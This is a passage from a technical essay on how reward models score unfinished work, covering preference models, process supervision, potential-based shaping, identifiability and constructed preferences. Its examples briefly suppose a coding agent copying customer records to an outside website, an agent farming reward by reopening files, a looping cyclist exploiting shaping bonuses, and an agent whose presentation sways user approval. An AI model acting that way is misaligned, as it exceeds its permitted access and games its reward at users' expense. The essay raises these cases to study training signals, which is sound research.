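If a learner interprets this choice as cumulative advantage and uses the correct grid, which does not wrap around, it will wrongly infer a reward at the left end. The cumulative advantage model assumes that people recognise the best actions, so if the person favours moving left, then moving left must be good. In the real grid, that is true only if there is something valuable at the left end. An agent that maximises the learned reward will therefore go left and stay away from the treasure.

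A learner that assumes bootstrapped return fits $r$ and $V$ separately, so it can attribute the mistake to $V$. It gives the left end a high $V$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. It can tell the two apart because $V$ depends only on where a clip stops. If two clips stop in the same cell, $V$ cancels and the person's choice reflects only the rewards along the way. The agent can then discard the person's $V$ and plan with $r$ and its own knowledge of the grid.

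This protection depends on people choosing by bootstrapped return. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people instead choose by cumulative advantage while holding false beliefs, a learner that assumes bootstrapped return also learns the wrong rewards. It learns their mistaken advantages as rewards, including a high reward for moving left from the leftmost cell.

### The Alignment Theorem

Behind the example is a general result, which rests on two axioms. One concerns preferences over lotteries whose prizes are complete, infinite futures. It requires that some reward function $r$ expresses these preferences, so that the person prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected total reward in the long run. The other axiom links complete futures to partial trajectories. It requires that there is some imagined policy $\pi$ and some imagined set of rules for the world $P$ such that

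$$h \succeq h' \quad \text{if and only if} \quad \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h) \succeq \mathbb{P}_{\pi,P}(\cdot \mid h').$$

The person prefers one partial trajectory to another exactly when they prefer the lottery that begins with it and continues as they imagine. Their imagined continuation doesn't have to be accurate.

Given these axioms, the Alignment Theorem guarantees that some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all of the person's preferences between partial trajectories through the bootstrapped return. In any such pair, $r$ correctly expresses the person's preferences over complete futures. A learner that matches a person's judgments of partial work this way has therefore found that person's goals, whatever the person believes about the world.

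The axiom that links the two sets of preferences requires people to rank unfinished histories by the complete futures they expect. This is the first view's formula with the person's imagined continuation in place of the agent's actual one, so the axiom is a strong assumption for anyone who wants to treat judgments of partial work as independent. Someone who dislikes a step for its own sake can still satisfy the axiom, provided that $r$ includes the dislike, but someone whose opinion of partial work has no connection to any expected future violates it.

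The theorem also requires that, in the imagined future, the long-run share of time spent in each state does not depend on the starting point. In effect, nothing that happens in a clip can have permanent consequences. An agent that deletes the company's only copy of its invoices seems to break this condition. Tasks that end can meet it if every run goes to the same final state and the reward is given on the step into that state, but then that last reward has to account for all the lasting damage.

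Another requirement is that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and that the person can see both. But a user watching a coding agent's screen does not see everything the agent has changed. The person's beliefs about how the world works must also stay fixed, but real observers revise theirs. For example, someone who has watched an agent recover from two errors will worry less about the next one. Marklund and Van Roy suggest relaxing both assumptions in future work.

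Marklund and Van Roy's method also needed a lot of data. They tested it on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people, one of whom believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the same goal from both, but it took roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the estimates of future reward were large relative to the rewards themselves, and faster when both clips ended in the same state. The invoicing fix would be an extreme case of large estimates. If acceptance is all that counts, a clip from the middle of the run contains no reward, so choices between such clips would reflect only the user's expectations.

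### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested whether real people look beyond the end of a clip, using workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these amounts by reading instructions and driving the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Knox and colleagues had picked many of these pairs because partial return and cumulative advantage gave different predictions for them.

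Knox and colleagues excluded 58 of 143 participants for doing too badly on a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at some point, hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 supplied 1,812 preferences. The researchers measured how well each model predicted choices it had not been fitted to, using the average negative log-probability of the actual choice, where lower is better. Guessing scored 0.693, partial return 0.620 and cumulative advantage 0.573, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 56% for the choice the person made. Cumulative advantage predicted best, but no model came close to explaining all the choices, partly because some answers were "same", which no model could predict better than a coin flip.

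A more flexible model fits better, at 0.548. It gives separate weights to the reward inside the clip, the value of the last state and the value of the first. With the weight on the clip's reward scaled to 1, the last state received 0.94 and the first state −0.53. For the last and first states respectively, partial return would need weights of 0 and 0, bootstrapped return 1 and 0, and cumulative advantage 1 and −1. These participants therefore weighted the last state's value almost as heavily as the clip's reward and subtracted about half as much of the first state's value as cumulative advantage requires, which puts them roughly midway between cumulative advantage and bootstrapped return. When Knox and colleagues used the choices to learn a reward function, cumulative advantage did at least as well as a version of bootstrapped return that assumes optimal play.

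The study gives good evidence that people who understand a goal consider what could happen after a clip ends. It is weaker evidence about preferences people already had, because the participants had learned their goal, in dollars, a few minutes earlier, and the filter removed those whose choices most clearly conflicted with it. It is also much easier to look ahead in a grid with visible sheep than in a half-edited program.

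*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose by cumulative advantage, a reward model that assumes they choose by partial return learns an approximation of the advantage function, which its developers mistake for the reward. The mistake is harmless if the approximation is perfect, because maximising exact advantages leads to the same best policies, but small errors can matter. If the coding agent earned a slightly positive score each time it reopened a file, it would do best by reopening files for ever. Knox and colleagues generated all the preferences in their experiments by formula, so these results describe what would follow if people chose by cumulative advantage.

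Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, a method that trains a policy on clip comparisons without a reward model, make a different assumption about the rater. They object that a person may have no idea what the best policy would do, and so can't judge how far an action falls short of it. They assume instead that the rater adds up the rewards in the clip and then adds a rough estimate of how well the policy on the screen will do from there. In their notation the estimate is

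$$\hat{Q}(s_L, a_L) = Q^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s_L, a_L) + \xi, \qquad |\xi| \le \nu,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy that produced the clip, $(s_L, a_L)$ is the clip's last state and action, and $\xi$ is an error of at most $\nu$. This is a bootstrapped return in which the person's beliefs are approximately correct. It asks less of raters, who only need to extrapolate from what they have just watched. But it is a modelling assumption, and a bounded error rules out the confident mistake in the treasure grid unless $\nu$ is large.

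People also judge unfinished work without being asked to compare anything. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 occasions when 120 people interrupted a robot mid-task and redirected it. Each time, the person presumably preferred their correction to what the robot was about to do, and presumably thought things had been getting worse just before they stepped in. Scores learned from the corrections were particularly good at identifying the person's goal, and scores learned from the lead-up predicted well when people would intervene. Wang notes that decisions to intervene do not always match the robot's actual success or failure. People may be reacting partly to the behaviour itself, but they may also be mispredicting the outcome.

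There is less work of this kind on text. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which users compare truncated prompts for an image generator, such as "A painting of..." and "A photo of...". In the paper's simulated-feedback experiments, a language model stood in for the users. It is also unclear whether a person would be judging anything in such short fragments other than the picture they expect to get.

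### Correct steps and promising steps

Mathematical reasoning is easier to judge partway through because a reader can check each step. The best-known collection of such judgments is PRM800K, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 human labels for individual steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to competition problems.

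Labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and reasonable, something a smart student might try, even if a better step was available. A negative step was wrong, irrelevant, too unclear to follow or an obvious dead end. A neutral step was acceptable but added little, or was technically valid but misleading. For most of the data, labellers stopped at the first mistake.

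Under this rule, people judge the step itself and, to some extent, where it leads, but not how likely the solution is to succeed. For example, multiplying out the brackets in $(x-2)(x-3) = 0$ is correct, but it moves away from the answer, which can be read directly from the factored form. A strong solver will factor the expression again and still reach the answer, while a weak one may not. The step's value therefore depends on who continues, even though it is correct either way. An error can also improve the chance of success, as when a coding agent opens the wrong file and that file happens to contain a second copy of the faulty line.

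The same gap appears when we combine the labels. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. If those probabilities are accurate, this is the chance that the solution contains no mistakes. The chance of a correct final answer can be higher, because some mistakes cancel out or get corrected. How closely these human labels agree with labels from automatic continuation is an empirical question.

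### Supervising the process for its own sake

If a correct step and a promising step can differ, someone has to decide which to reward. One reason to reward steps that people endorse, even when an outcome is available to train on, is that people care how work gets done. Suppose the coding agent copies real customer records to an outside website to check its totals, then delivers an excellent patch. A user who sees only the patch will accept it, and training on that acceptance would reinforce the copying along with everything else. A reviewer who read the run would have objected to that step.

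In a related argument, Lightman and colleagues say that rewarding outcomes can reward bad reasoning that happens to end well, while rewarding steps encourages reasoning that people have approved and can follow. They also found that, when choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, a scorer trained on human step labels picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. This shows that step labels can help a system get mathematics right. But it is little evidence of whether they would stop a system from doing something its users object to, because solving a competition problem offers few opportunities for that.

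Stuhlmüller and Byun gave another reason in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). For long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research, nobody can observe the outcome in time to train on it, but people can still judge whether each piece of reasoning is sound. In such cases the first view's forecast can't be calibrated against outcomes, and people's judgments of the steps may be the only human signal.

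A defender of the first view can accept most of this, because the formula for value allows the final reward to depend on the whole trajectory, not just the output. If the user would reject any patch whose history includes copied customer records, then any state after the copying has low value, and the defender needs no separate theory of steps. This reply works only if somebody inspects the history before giving the final verdict. Comparisons of finished patches alone do not show what people think of the process, so a developer who wants to know must ask them about it in some form.

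A weakness of endorsement is that people can approve only what they understand. Under PRM800K's rule, labellers marked down steps that were correct but too unclear to follow. This encourages legible work, but it also penalises good ideas that the labeller fails to recognise. Experiments on training with an overseer's approval of each action give some evidence of how serious this problem is.

### Preferences over partial descriptions

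Some people may still find it odd to have a preference about something incomplete, as though a real preference had to concern how everything finally turns out. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey rejected that picture in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, preferences attach to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "the agent has corrected the date comparison". A proposition describes the world only in part and leaves everything else open. Its desirability $D$ measures how welcome the news would be that it is true. For two propositions $A$ and $B$ that cannot both be true, Jeffrey requires

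$$D(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,D(A) + P(B)\,D(B)}{P(A) + P(B)},$$

where $P$ is the person's own probability.

In the mathematician Ethan Bolker's version of the theory, any possible proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so no description is ever complete. Finished work therefore has no special status. When the user accepts the invoicing patch, they don't know whether it will fail next February or annoy the accountant. They are judging an incomplete description, and this differs from judging half the patch only in how much is unspecified.

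Abram Demski takes this further in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), where he argues against the idea that a rational agent's values must be a computable function of complete descriptions of the world, from which all its other preferences follow. He gives the example of a button that somebody should press at some point, with a utility of 1 if that ever happens and 0 if it never does. The preference makes sense, but no procedure can compute the utility of a world in which nobody has pressed the button yet, because it would have to check an infinite future. Demski prefers to start, as Jeffrey and Bolker do, from the events that an agent can think about, and to require only that its evaluations of them are consistent. On this account, a reviewer can have a legitimate opinion of a half-finished fix without first judging every patch it could lead to. Demski's example doesn't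 apply directly to a coding run, because a coding run ends. His argument shows that such opinions are legitimate, but not that they are reliable.

The obvious reply is that Jeffrey's desirabilities are still averages weighted by probability. Applying his rule to the half-finished fix $s$ and the patches $y$ that might follow gives

$$D(s) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid s)\,D(s \text{ and } y),$$

which looks very much like the first view's formula. Jeffrey lets the reviewer begin with an opinion of the partial work, but if that opinion doesn't match what they think of the possible endings and how likely they consider each one, something has to give.

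Two differences remain. First, the desirability on the right belongs to the patch together with its history, so a patch that involved copied customer records can be less desirable than an identical one that did not. Second, the probabilities are the person's own estimates of what the agent will do. The earlier value of 0.6 came from an agent that searched for other copies of the faulty line two-thirds of the time. A user who believes that it searches 90% of the time, with the same acceptance rates, should rate the state at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. This user is consistent but misinformed, and would have to lower the rating to 0.6 after learning how often the agent searches.

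Separating what people want from what they expect, as Marklund and Van Roy do, might correct for such errors, but it requires assumptions beyond those of Jeffrey's theory. If we set the desirability of a certainty to 0 and nothing is as bad as −1, we can replace every $P(A)$ with $P(A)(1 + D(A))$ and every $D(A)$ with $D(A)/(1 + D(A))$. The new numbers still obey Jeffrey's rule and rank all propositions in the same order. For example, suppose one user gives acceptance a probability of 0.6, with desirabilities of 0.4 for acceptance and −0.6 for rejection. The replacement produces a second user who gives acceptance a probability of 0.84, with desirabilities of about 0.29 and −1.5. No ranking of partial descriptions can distinguish these two users. Marklund and Van Roy can separate goals from beliefs because they assume that rewards add up step by step and that expectations depend only on the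 state in which a clip stops.

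## Third view: the score is a separate quantity that preferences do not fix

Even a complete ranking of partial descriptions would leave some doubt about a person's goals, and developers usually have far less, because they collect only choices between finished outputs. The third view is that these choices do not determine the score of unfinished work. Two independent arguments support this view, a mathematical one about what comparisons of finished work can reveal and a philosophical one about whether people have any preference at all about a state they have never considered.

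### What finished comparisons leave open

*A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines guided decoding with reward models. Its Theorem 1 shows that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss only on complete responses can give an unfinished prefix any score.

The proof treats the score of a prefix as a running total of rewards for its tokens:

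$$r(y_{1:i} \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} r(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1}).$$

Here $x$ is the request and $y_{1:i}$ is the first $i$ tokens of the response. Training constrains only the totals for complete responses. A four-token response has four token rewards but one total, so three of the rewards can take any values as long as the fourth makes up the difference. A total of 2 could come from rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, or from 100, −50, −50 and 2. After two tokens the running total is 1 in the first case and 50 in the second, but both versions predict the same choices between finished responses and have the same training loss. Responses that begin with the same tokens must share the rewards for those tokens, but each also has later tokens of its own, even if only an end marker, whose rewards can make up the difference.

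In Rashid and colleagues' extreme case, the reward model gives zero to every token except the last, which carries the whole score. It can compare finished responses perfectly. If it guides decoding, however, the language model writes everything before the last token as it would have done alone. For the invoicing fix, such a reward model would give zero to the halfway state, a better halfway state and a hopeless one.

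### Moving reward from one step to another

An older result explains how much freedom there is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave an agent's best policy unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. Let $\Phi_t$ be the potential of the state after $t$ steps, and $r_t$ the original reward for the next step. Without discounting, the new reward for that step is

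$$r'_t = r_t + (\Phi_{t+1} - \Phi_t).$$

When we add up a whole run of $T$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$r'_0 + \dots + r'_{T-1} = (r_0 + \dots + r_{T-1}) + \Phi_T - \Phi_0.$$

If the potential is zero at the start and at the end, the total does not change.

Suppose the coding agent's run has two steps, one from the bug report to the halfway state and one from there to the patch. The agent earns 1 at the end if the user accepts the patch and 0 otherwise. Giving the halfway state a potential of 5 adds 5 to the reward for the first step and subtracts 5 from the reward for the second. The first step then earns 5, and the second earns −4 if the user accepts or −5 if the user rejects. The totals are still 1 and 0, so comparing finished patches cannot reveal the change. But the running total at the halfway state has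 gone from 0 to 5, and a potential of −300 would have fitted the comparisons just as well.

For text, this is the same freedom as in Theorem 1. A prefix can be built in only one way, token by token, so any two sets of prefix scores that start at zero and agree on every finished response differ by a potential.

The best policy also stays the same. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 result, gives a short proof. The value of an action under the best policy equals the immediate reward plus the value of the best action afterwards. Subtracting $\Phi(s)$ from both sides of that equation, and adding and subtracting $\Phi(s')$ on the right, gives

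$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(s,a) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

This is the same equation with the new reward in place of the old one, so each action's new value is its old value minus $\Phi(s)$. The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their advantages do not change. The undiscounted version requires every run to end eventually.

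Other bonuses can change the goal. In Klassen's example, a cyclist loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at the destination, and a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward and a move back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, so the cyclist can keep gaining points by repeating them forever. (In an experiment that Klassen cites, a simulated cyclist circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.) If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each move forward, the move back loses an extra 3 points, and the two moves together lose 2 points, as they did before the bonus. Ng and colleagues proved that, apart from rescaling all rewards, adding a change in potential is the only modification guaranteed to preserve the goal without further knowledge of the environment.

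### Why the forecast survives

The first view is consistent with this result. A potential of 5 at the halfway point raises the running total there by 5, but it lowers the expected reward from the remaining steps by the same amount. If the user would accept 60% of the resulting patches, the running total is 5 and the expected remainder is 0.6 − 5 = −4.4, so the expected final total is still 0.6. Given a continuation policy and a scale for the final reward, preferences over finished patches therefore fix the forecast, but not the running total or the reward for each step. A reward model's score for a prefix need not be the forecast.

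An agent that learns the best policy for the whole task will behave the same under either set of rewards, but a search that compares running totals partway through may behave differently. Suppose one half-finished fix always leads to an accepted patch and another always leads to a rejected one. If the first has a potential of 0 and the second has a potential of 5, the search will discard the first.

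### Which rewards the data can identify

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much different kinds of preference data can reveal about a reward function. They assume that a true reward function exists and that the learner has unlimited data, then find all the other reward functions that would have produced the same data. If there are any, the true reward is only partially identifiable.

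| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between complete trajectories | Potentials that are equal at all starting states |
| Preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | The same potentials, and the overall scale |
| Noisy choices between partial trajectories | No potentials |
| Error-free rankings of partial trajectories | The overall scale and, in some environments, the relative sizes of rewards |

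(Rewards for steps that can never occur also remain undetermined in every case.)

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem describes preferences over lotteries. Even if a user could rank every lottery over finished patches, those rankings would not determine the step rewards.

Choices between partial trajectories remove this freedom because they include very short ones. In Skalse and colleagues' model, a person may compare a single step with nothing at all, and how often they choose the step reveals its reward. If they choose it 73% of the time, its reward is 1 in Bradley-Terry units. Noisy choices are therefore more informative than error-free ones. These results depend on the exact form of the noise, which Skalse and colleagues acknowledge real people are unlikely to match. They also discount later rewards slightly in their proofs, which adds a discount factor to the shaping formula.

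The result for partial trajectories also assumes that people judge a clip by its partial return, which the delivery-game experiment gave reasons to doubt. If people choose by cumulative advantage, clip comparisons cannot reveal the potential, because shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. If they choose by bootstrapped return, comparing clips that begin in the same state cannot reveal it either, because the potential subtracts from the expected return after the clip whatever it adds to the clip's rewards. So judgments of partial work determine the step rewards only if the developer also has the right model of how people make those judgments.

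The implicit step scores that Yuan and colleagues obtained from finished responses are consistent with Theorem 1, because Yuan and colleagues first restricted the reward to a particular form, the log-ratio between a trained model and a reference model. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show what this restriction does in direct preference optimization, which uses the same log-ratio to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. At the optimum, the scaled log-ratio is an advantage, as it was for Oh and colleagues, and for text it equals $r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$. This is the original reward plus the change in a potential, the exponential average $V^*$. (The potential is not zero at the start, but its starting value cancels when both responses answer the same request.) The log-ratio therefore selects, from an infinite family of reward functions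 that fit the comparisons equally well, the one whose step rewards are advantages. That is a sensible choice for assigning credit to steps, but the comparisons do not favour it over other members of the family, such as the reward function that puts everything on the last token. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) likewise notes that a Bradley-Terry model of whole responses does not model preferences between their parts.

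### Do trained networks avoid the problem?

A natural reply is that a neural network computes every score with the same parameters. If it learns that good patches contain a corrected date comparison, it will probably also raise its score for a half-finished patch that contains one. The correlations between partial and final scores in *Adaptive Blockwise Search* are consistent with this.

Some of Rashid and colleagues' own results fit it too. They had a language model summarise Reddit posts, guided by a reward model trained only on complete summaries. These summaries averaged 1.57 on a separate reward model, compared with −0.11 for summaries sampled without guidance. Arbitrary prefix scores would be unlikely to help that much. The comparison is imperfect because the guided method always took the top-scoring token while the unguided one sampled at random, and because a reward model, rather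 than people, scored the summaries.

They also ran a small check with people, using 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They left a quarter of the pairs whole and cut the rest to 25%, 50% or 75% of their length, in equal numbers. Two people picked the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete. Leaving out ties, a reward model trained on complete summaries agreed with them 80% of the time on whole summaries, but only 50%, 43% and 50% on the shortened ones. With about ten pairs at each length, these results give reason to suspect that the model's scores for partial summaries don't match human judgments, but they don't establish it.

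Theorem 1 describes what the data permit, not what networks usually learn. Smooth generalisation is a good reason to reject the claim that prefix scores from ordinary reward models must be meaningless, but it does not determine what they mean, because there is more than one smooth way to extend a score to unfinished work. Two networks could agree on every finished patch and still score the half-finished invoicing fix differently. One might treat it as a finished patch with a faulty line left in the second file and score it low, while the other might respond to the correct edit and score it high. Which network a developer gets depends on the architecture, the pretraining and the examples, and the user's choices cannot show which is right.

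Developers who want to rely less on luck can train on prefixes directly, as Rashid and colleagues do. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) adds a requirement that scores for partial and complete responses be consistent, and gives less weight to short prefixes, where the scores of two candidates tend to be close and the reward model is less confident. Both methods require the developer to assume something about prefixes that is not in the original comparisons.

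### Preferences that people construct when asked

So far, the difficulty has been that we cannot identify the right score from the data. Skalse and colleagues assume in their proofs that a true reward function exists. The philosophical argument is that there may not be one, since a user may have no preference about the halfway state until somebody asks for one.

*The Construction of Preference*, a research collection edited by the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, presents evidence that people often construct their preferences on the spot, using whatever cues are available. Slovic's earlier article of the same title (1995) illustrates the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research fits the third umpire best.

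Much of the evidence comes from preference reversals. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers two bets, in chips worth 25 cents each:

- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. The experimenters also asked each person for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. Choosing and pricing should rank the bets in the same order, just as a pan balance and a spring scale agree about which of two objects is heavier.

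Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced only 10% of such reversals to preferences that run in a circle. The other 90% arose because the two ways of asking gave different answers, probably because people focus more on the amounts of money when naming a price and more on the chance of winning when choosing. Consistent with this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners rather than money.

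The effect can be large. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

These experiments asked everyone for their preferences, so they don't directly show what, if anything, people preferred beforehand. But if two equally legitimate questions produce opposite rankings, and nothing else about the person favours either ranking, it is hard to see what could have made one of them the real one before anybody asked. Slovic applies this to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. It poorly describes a user who is certain they don't want their invoices deleted, but it could well describe someone rating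 a half-edited program for the first time.

### Signs of construction in feedback for AI

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to the ratings that developers collect. It distinguishes among constructed preferences, non-attitudes (answers from people who have no opinion), and differences in how raters understand the question. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Genuine preferences should stay the same when the question is repeated or reworded.

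Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that inconsistent raters shift the results in a particular direction instead of cancelling each other out, but not that they had no preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. They studied ordinary ratings, not ratings of unfinished work, where clear differences in quality may be harder to see.

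*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that changing only the question can shift people's stated preferences towards the preference model a learning algorithm assumes, although the effect varies with the task and the model. Whether people seem to judge clips by partial return or by cumulative advantage may therefore depend partly on how researchers ask.

Answering can also change what people want later. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) discusses choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has secretly switched their answer. In earlier experiments, a switched choice between faces carried over into people's later choices, and switched answers about politics shifted their voting intentions.

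### Dispositions and discovered preferences

On a dispositional account of preference, people can have preferences about things they have never considered. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, a user prefers one plan to another if they would choose it after reading both. Preferences that never lead to a choice are ordinary. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of a person who wanted Hillary Clinton to be elected president in 2008, an outcome no one person could decide.

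The phrase "would choose" is a problem because reversals show that the answer can depend on the method of asking. A defender can reply that the person has several dispositions, one for each method. The casino gamblers were already disposed, before the experiment began, to choose one bet and to put a higher price on the other. Ghafouri and colleagues allow for something similar when they say that a person who picks one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for it. This reply preserves the facts about what a person would choose under each method, but it gives up the idea of a single preference that every fair question would reveal.

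The economist Charles Plott offered a more optimistic account, the "discovered preference hypothesis", in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). It holds that people have consistent underlying preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them, and that their first answers to unfamiliar questions are unreliable because they are still learning. In the earlier *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, Plott conceded that direct tests can reject the theory of rational choice, and argued that economists keep it because no alternative achieves as much.

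In 1979 Plott and David Grether set out to discredit the work on preference reversals and found that the reversals persisted, even with special incentives. But some later evidence supports Plott. According to Slovic, two teams eliminated the reversals in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. We would expect this result whether people were discovering their preferences or the penalties were simply teaching them to be consistent. To tell which, researchers would need to check whether groups that start with different questions and prices end up with the same preferences or settle wherever their training pushed them.

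### A plan nobody has read

Suppose the coding agent has written two plans for the invoicing problem, and nobody has asked the user about them yet. The short plan corrects the faulty line wherever it occurs, and the thorough plan rewrites all the program's date handling. In a direct choice, the user would pick the thorough plan because it is easier to justify, but they would agree to pay more for the short one.

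If preferences are constructed, the user does not prefer either plan at this point. A scorer that rates the thorough plan higher is neither right nor wrong about what the user wants, and no amount of data would change that. Developers can still ask the user, but by asking they help create the answer. Slovic quotes a recommendation that people who design surveys on unfamiliar subjects should think of themselves as architects, not archaeologists, and take responsibility for building a defensible expression of value.

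On the dispositional account, what the user would choose and what they would pay are two different facts. The score can be right or wrong once the developer has said which question it answers and what the user would know when answering. The developer could leave out these details if every reasonable question gave the same result.

If Plott is right, one of the plans suits the user better by the user's own standards. The user may not know which until they have read many plans and lived with the results. Their first reaction is therefore weak evidence, and a score could be correct even when they disagree with it.

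Missing data about a user's opinion calls for a different remedy than the absence of an opinion. If the user has a firm opinion of half-finished fixes that comparisons of finished patches don't capture, the developer should ask about half-finished fixes. If the user has no opinion, more questions will produce answers, but the answers won't reveal an opinion that existed before the questions.

A forecast can have a right answer in either case. The user will eventually accept or reject the patch, and how often the user accepts under a given continuation policy is a fact, even if the user never forms a view of the plan. But the final verdict may be constructed too. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that an AI system can help form the preferences it is supposed to satisfy. The coding agent writes the message introducing its patch, which may affect the user's decision. An accurate forecast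 for an unfinished state could then be high partly because the agent is good at presenting its work.

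## Which continuation the score assumes

Even a perfect forecast of whether users will accept the half-finished invoicing fix depends on who finishes it. Users accept 80% of the patches if the agent next searches for other copies of the faulty line, and 20% if it hands over its work immediately. The value of the state is therefore 0.2 plus 0.6 times the chance that the agent searches, and that chance depends on whose behaviour we assume.

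| Who finishes the work | Chance of searching | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A reference model (say, the agent before its latest training) | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| The current policy | 2/3 | 0.60 |
| An agent that always makes the better choice | 1 | 0.80 |
| The agent that the user imagines | 9/10 | 0.74 |

The last row matters to anyone who collects people's judgments of partial work, because a person who chooses by bootstrapped return adds their own estimate of what comes next. They may not have the agent in mind, since a programmer reading the half-finished fix may imagine how they would finish it themselves. Developers who build scorers mostly choose among the other three rows.

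### A reference model or the current policy

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for steering a language model without retraining it. The score of a prefix, $V^{\star}$, is its value when the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ writes the rest of the text, and a separate model learns to predict this score. The system picks each next token with probability proportional to its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ times $e^{\lambda V^{\star}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance.

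A candidate token's score assumes that the reference model will write the rest of the text alone, but the scorer also helps choose the later tokens. If this guidance works, the scores are too low for most prefixes, and may be further off for some than for others.

The method worked despite the mismatch. In one experiment, the reward came from a model trained on human comparisons of finished responses, and a larger language model judged the results for helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among several short blocks of text by their scores improved the responses substantially, while choosing token by token helped little. Mudgal and colleagues then used the same scorer to guide a different base model, which worked about as well as sampling many whole responses and keeping the best. So a score can still be useful when a different model finishes the response. The two models belonged to the same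 family, though, and probably continued most prefixes in similar ways. The scorer also predicted human preferences only roughly. It gave the higher score to the response people preferred in only 63% of held-out pairs of finished responses, compared with 71% for the reward model.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, instead assume that the current policy produces the continuation. They work on problems with checkable answers, so the outcome is whether the answer is correct, not a human preference. They train the scorer on recent runs and label every prefix in a run with the run's final result. A mistaken step in a successful run still gets a 1, because the label records only how that continuation turned out. They call the target "continuation-policy dependent" and keep retraining the scorer as the policy changes.

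A value under the current policy also assumes that the agent will keep its present habits. Suppose that writing a test helps only if the agent later runs it, and this agent never runs tests. Writing one then has no advantage, so training on these advantages won't encourage the agent to write tests, even though writing and running them would be a good habit.

### The best ending or the average one

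Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, argue that the score shouldn't depend on a reference model at all. In their example, the reference model can continue a risky prefix in two ways, which are equally likely and end at rewards of 6 and −6. It always continues a safe prefix to a reward of 4. The averages are

$$0.5(6) + 0.5(-6) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1(4) = 4,$$

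so Controlled Decoding prefers the safe prefix. The best possible endings are 6 and 4, so a rule that looks only at the best case prefers the risky one.

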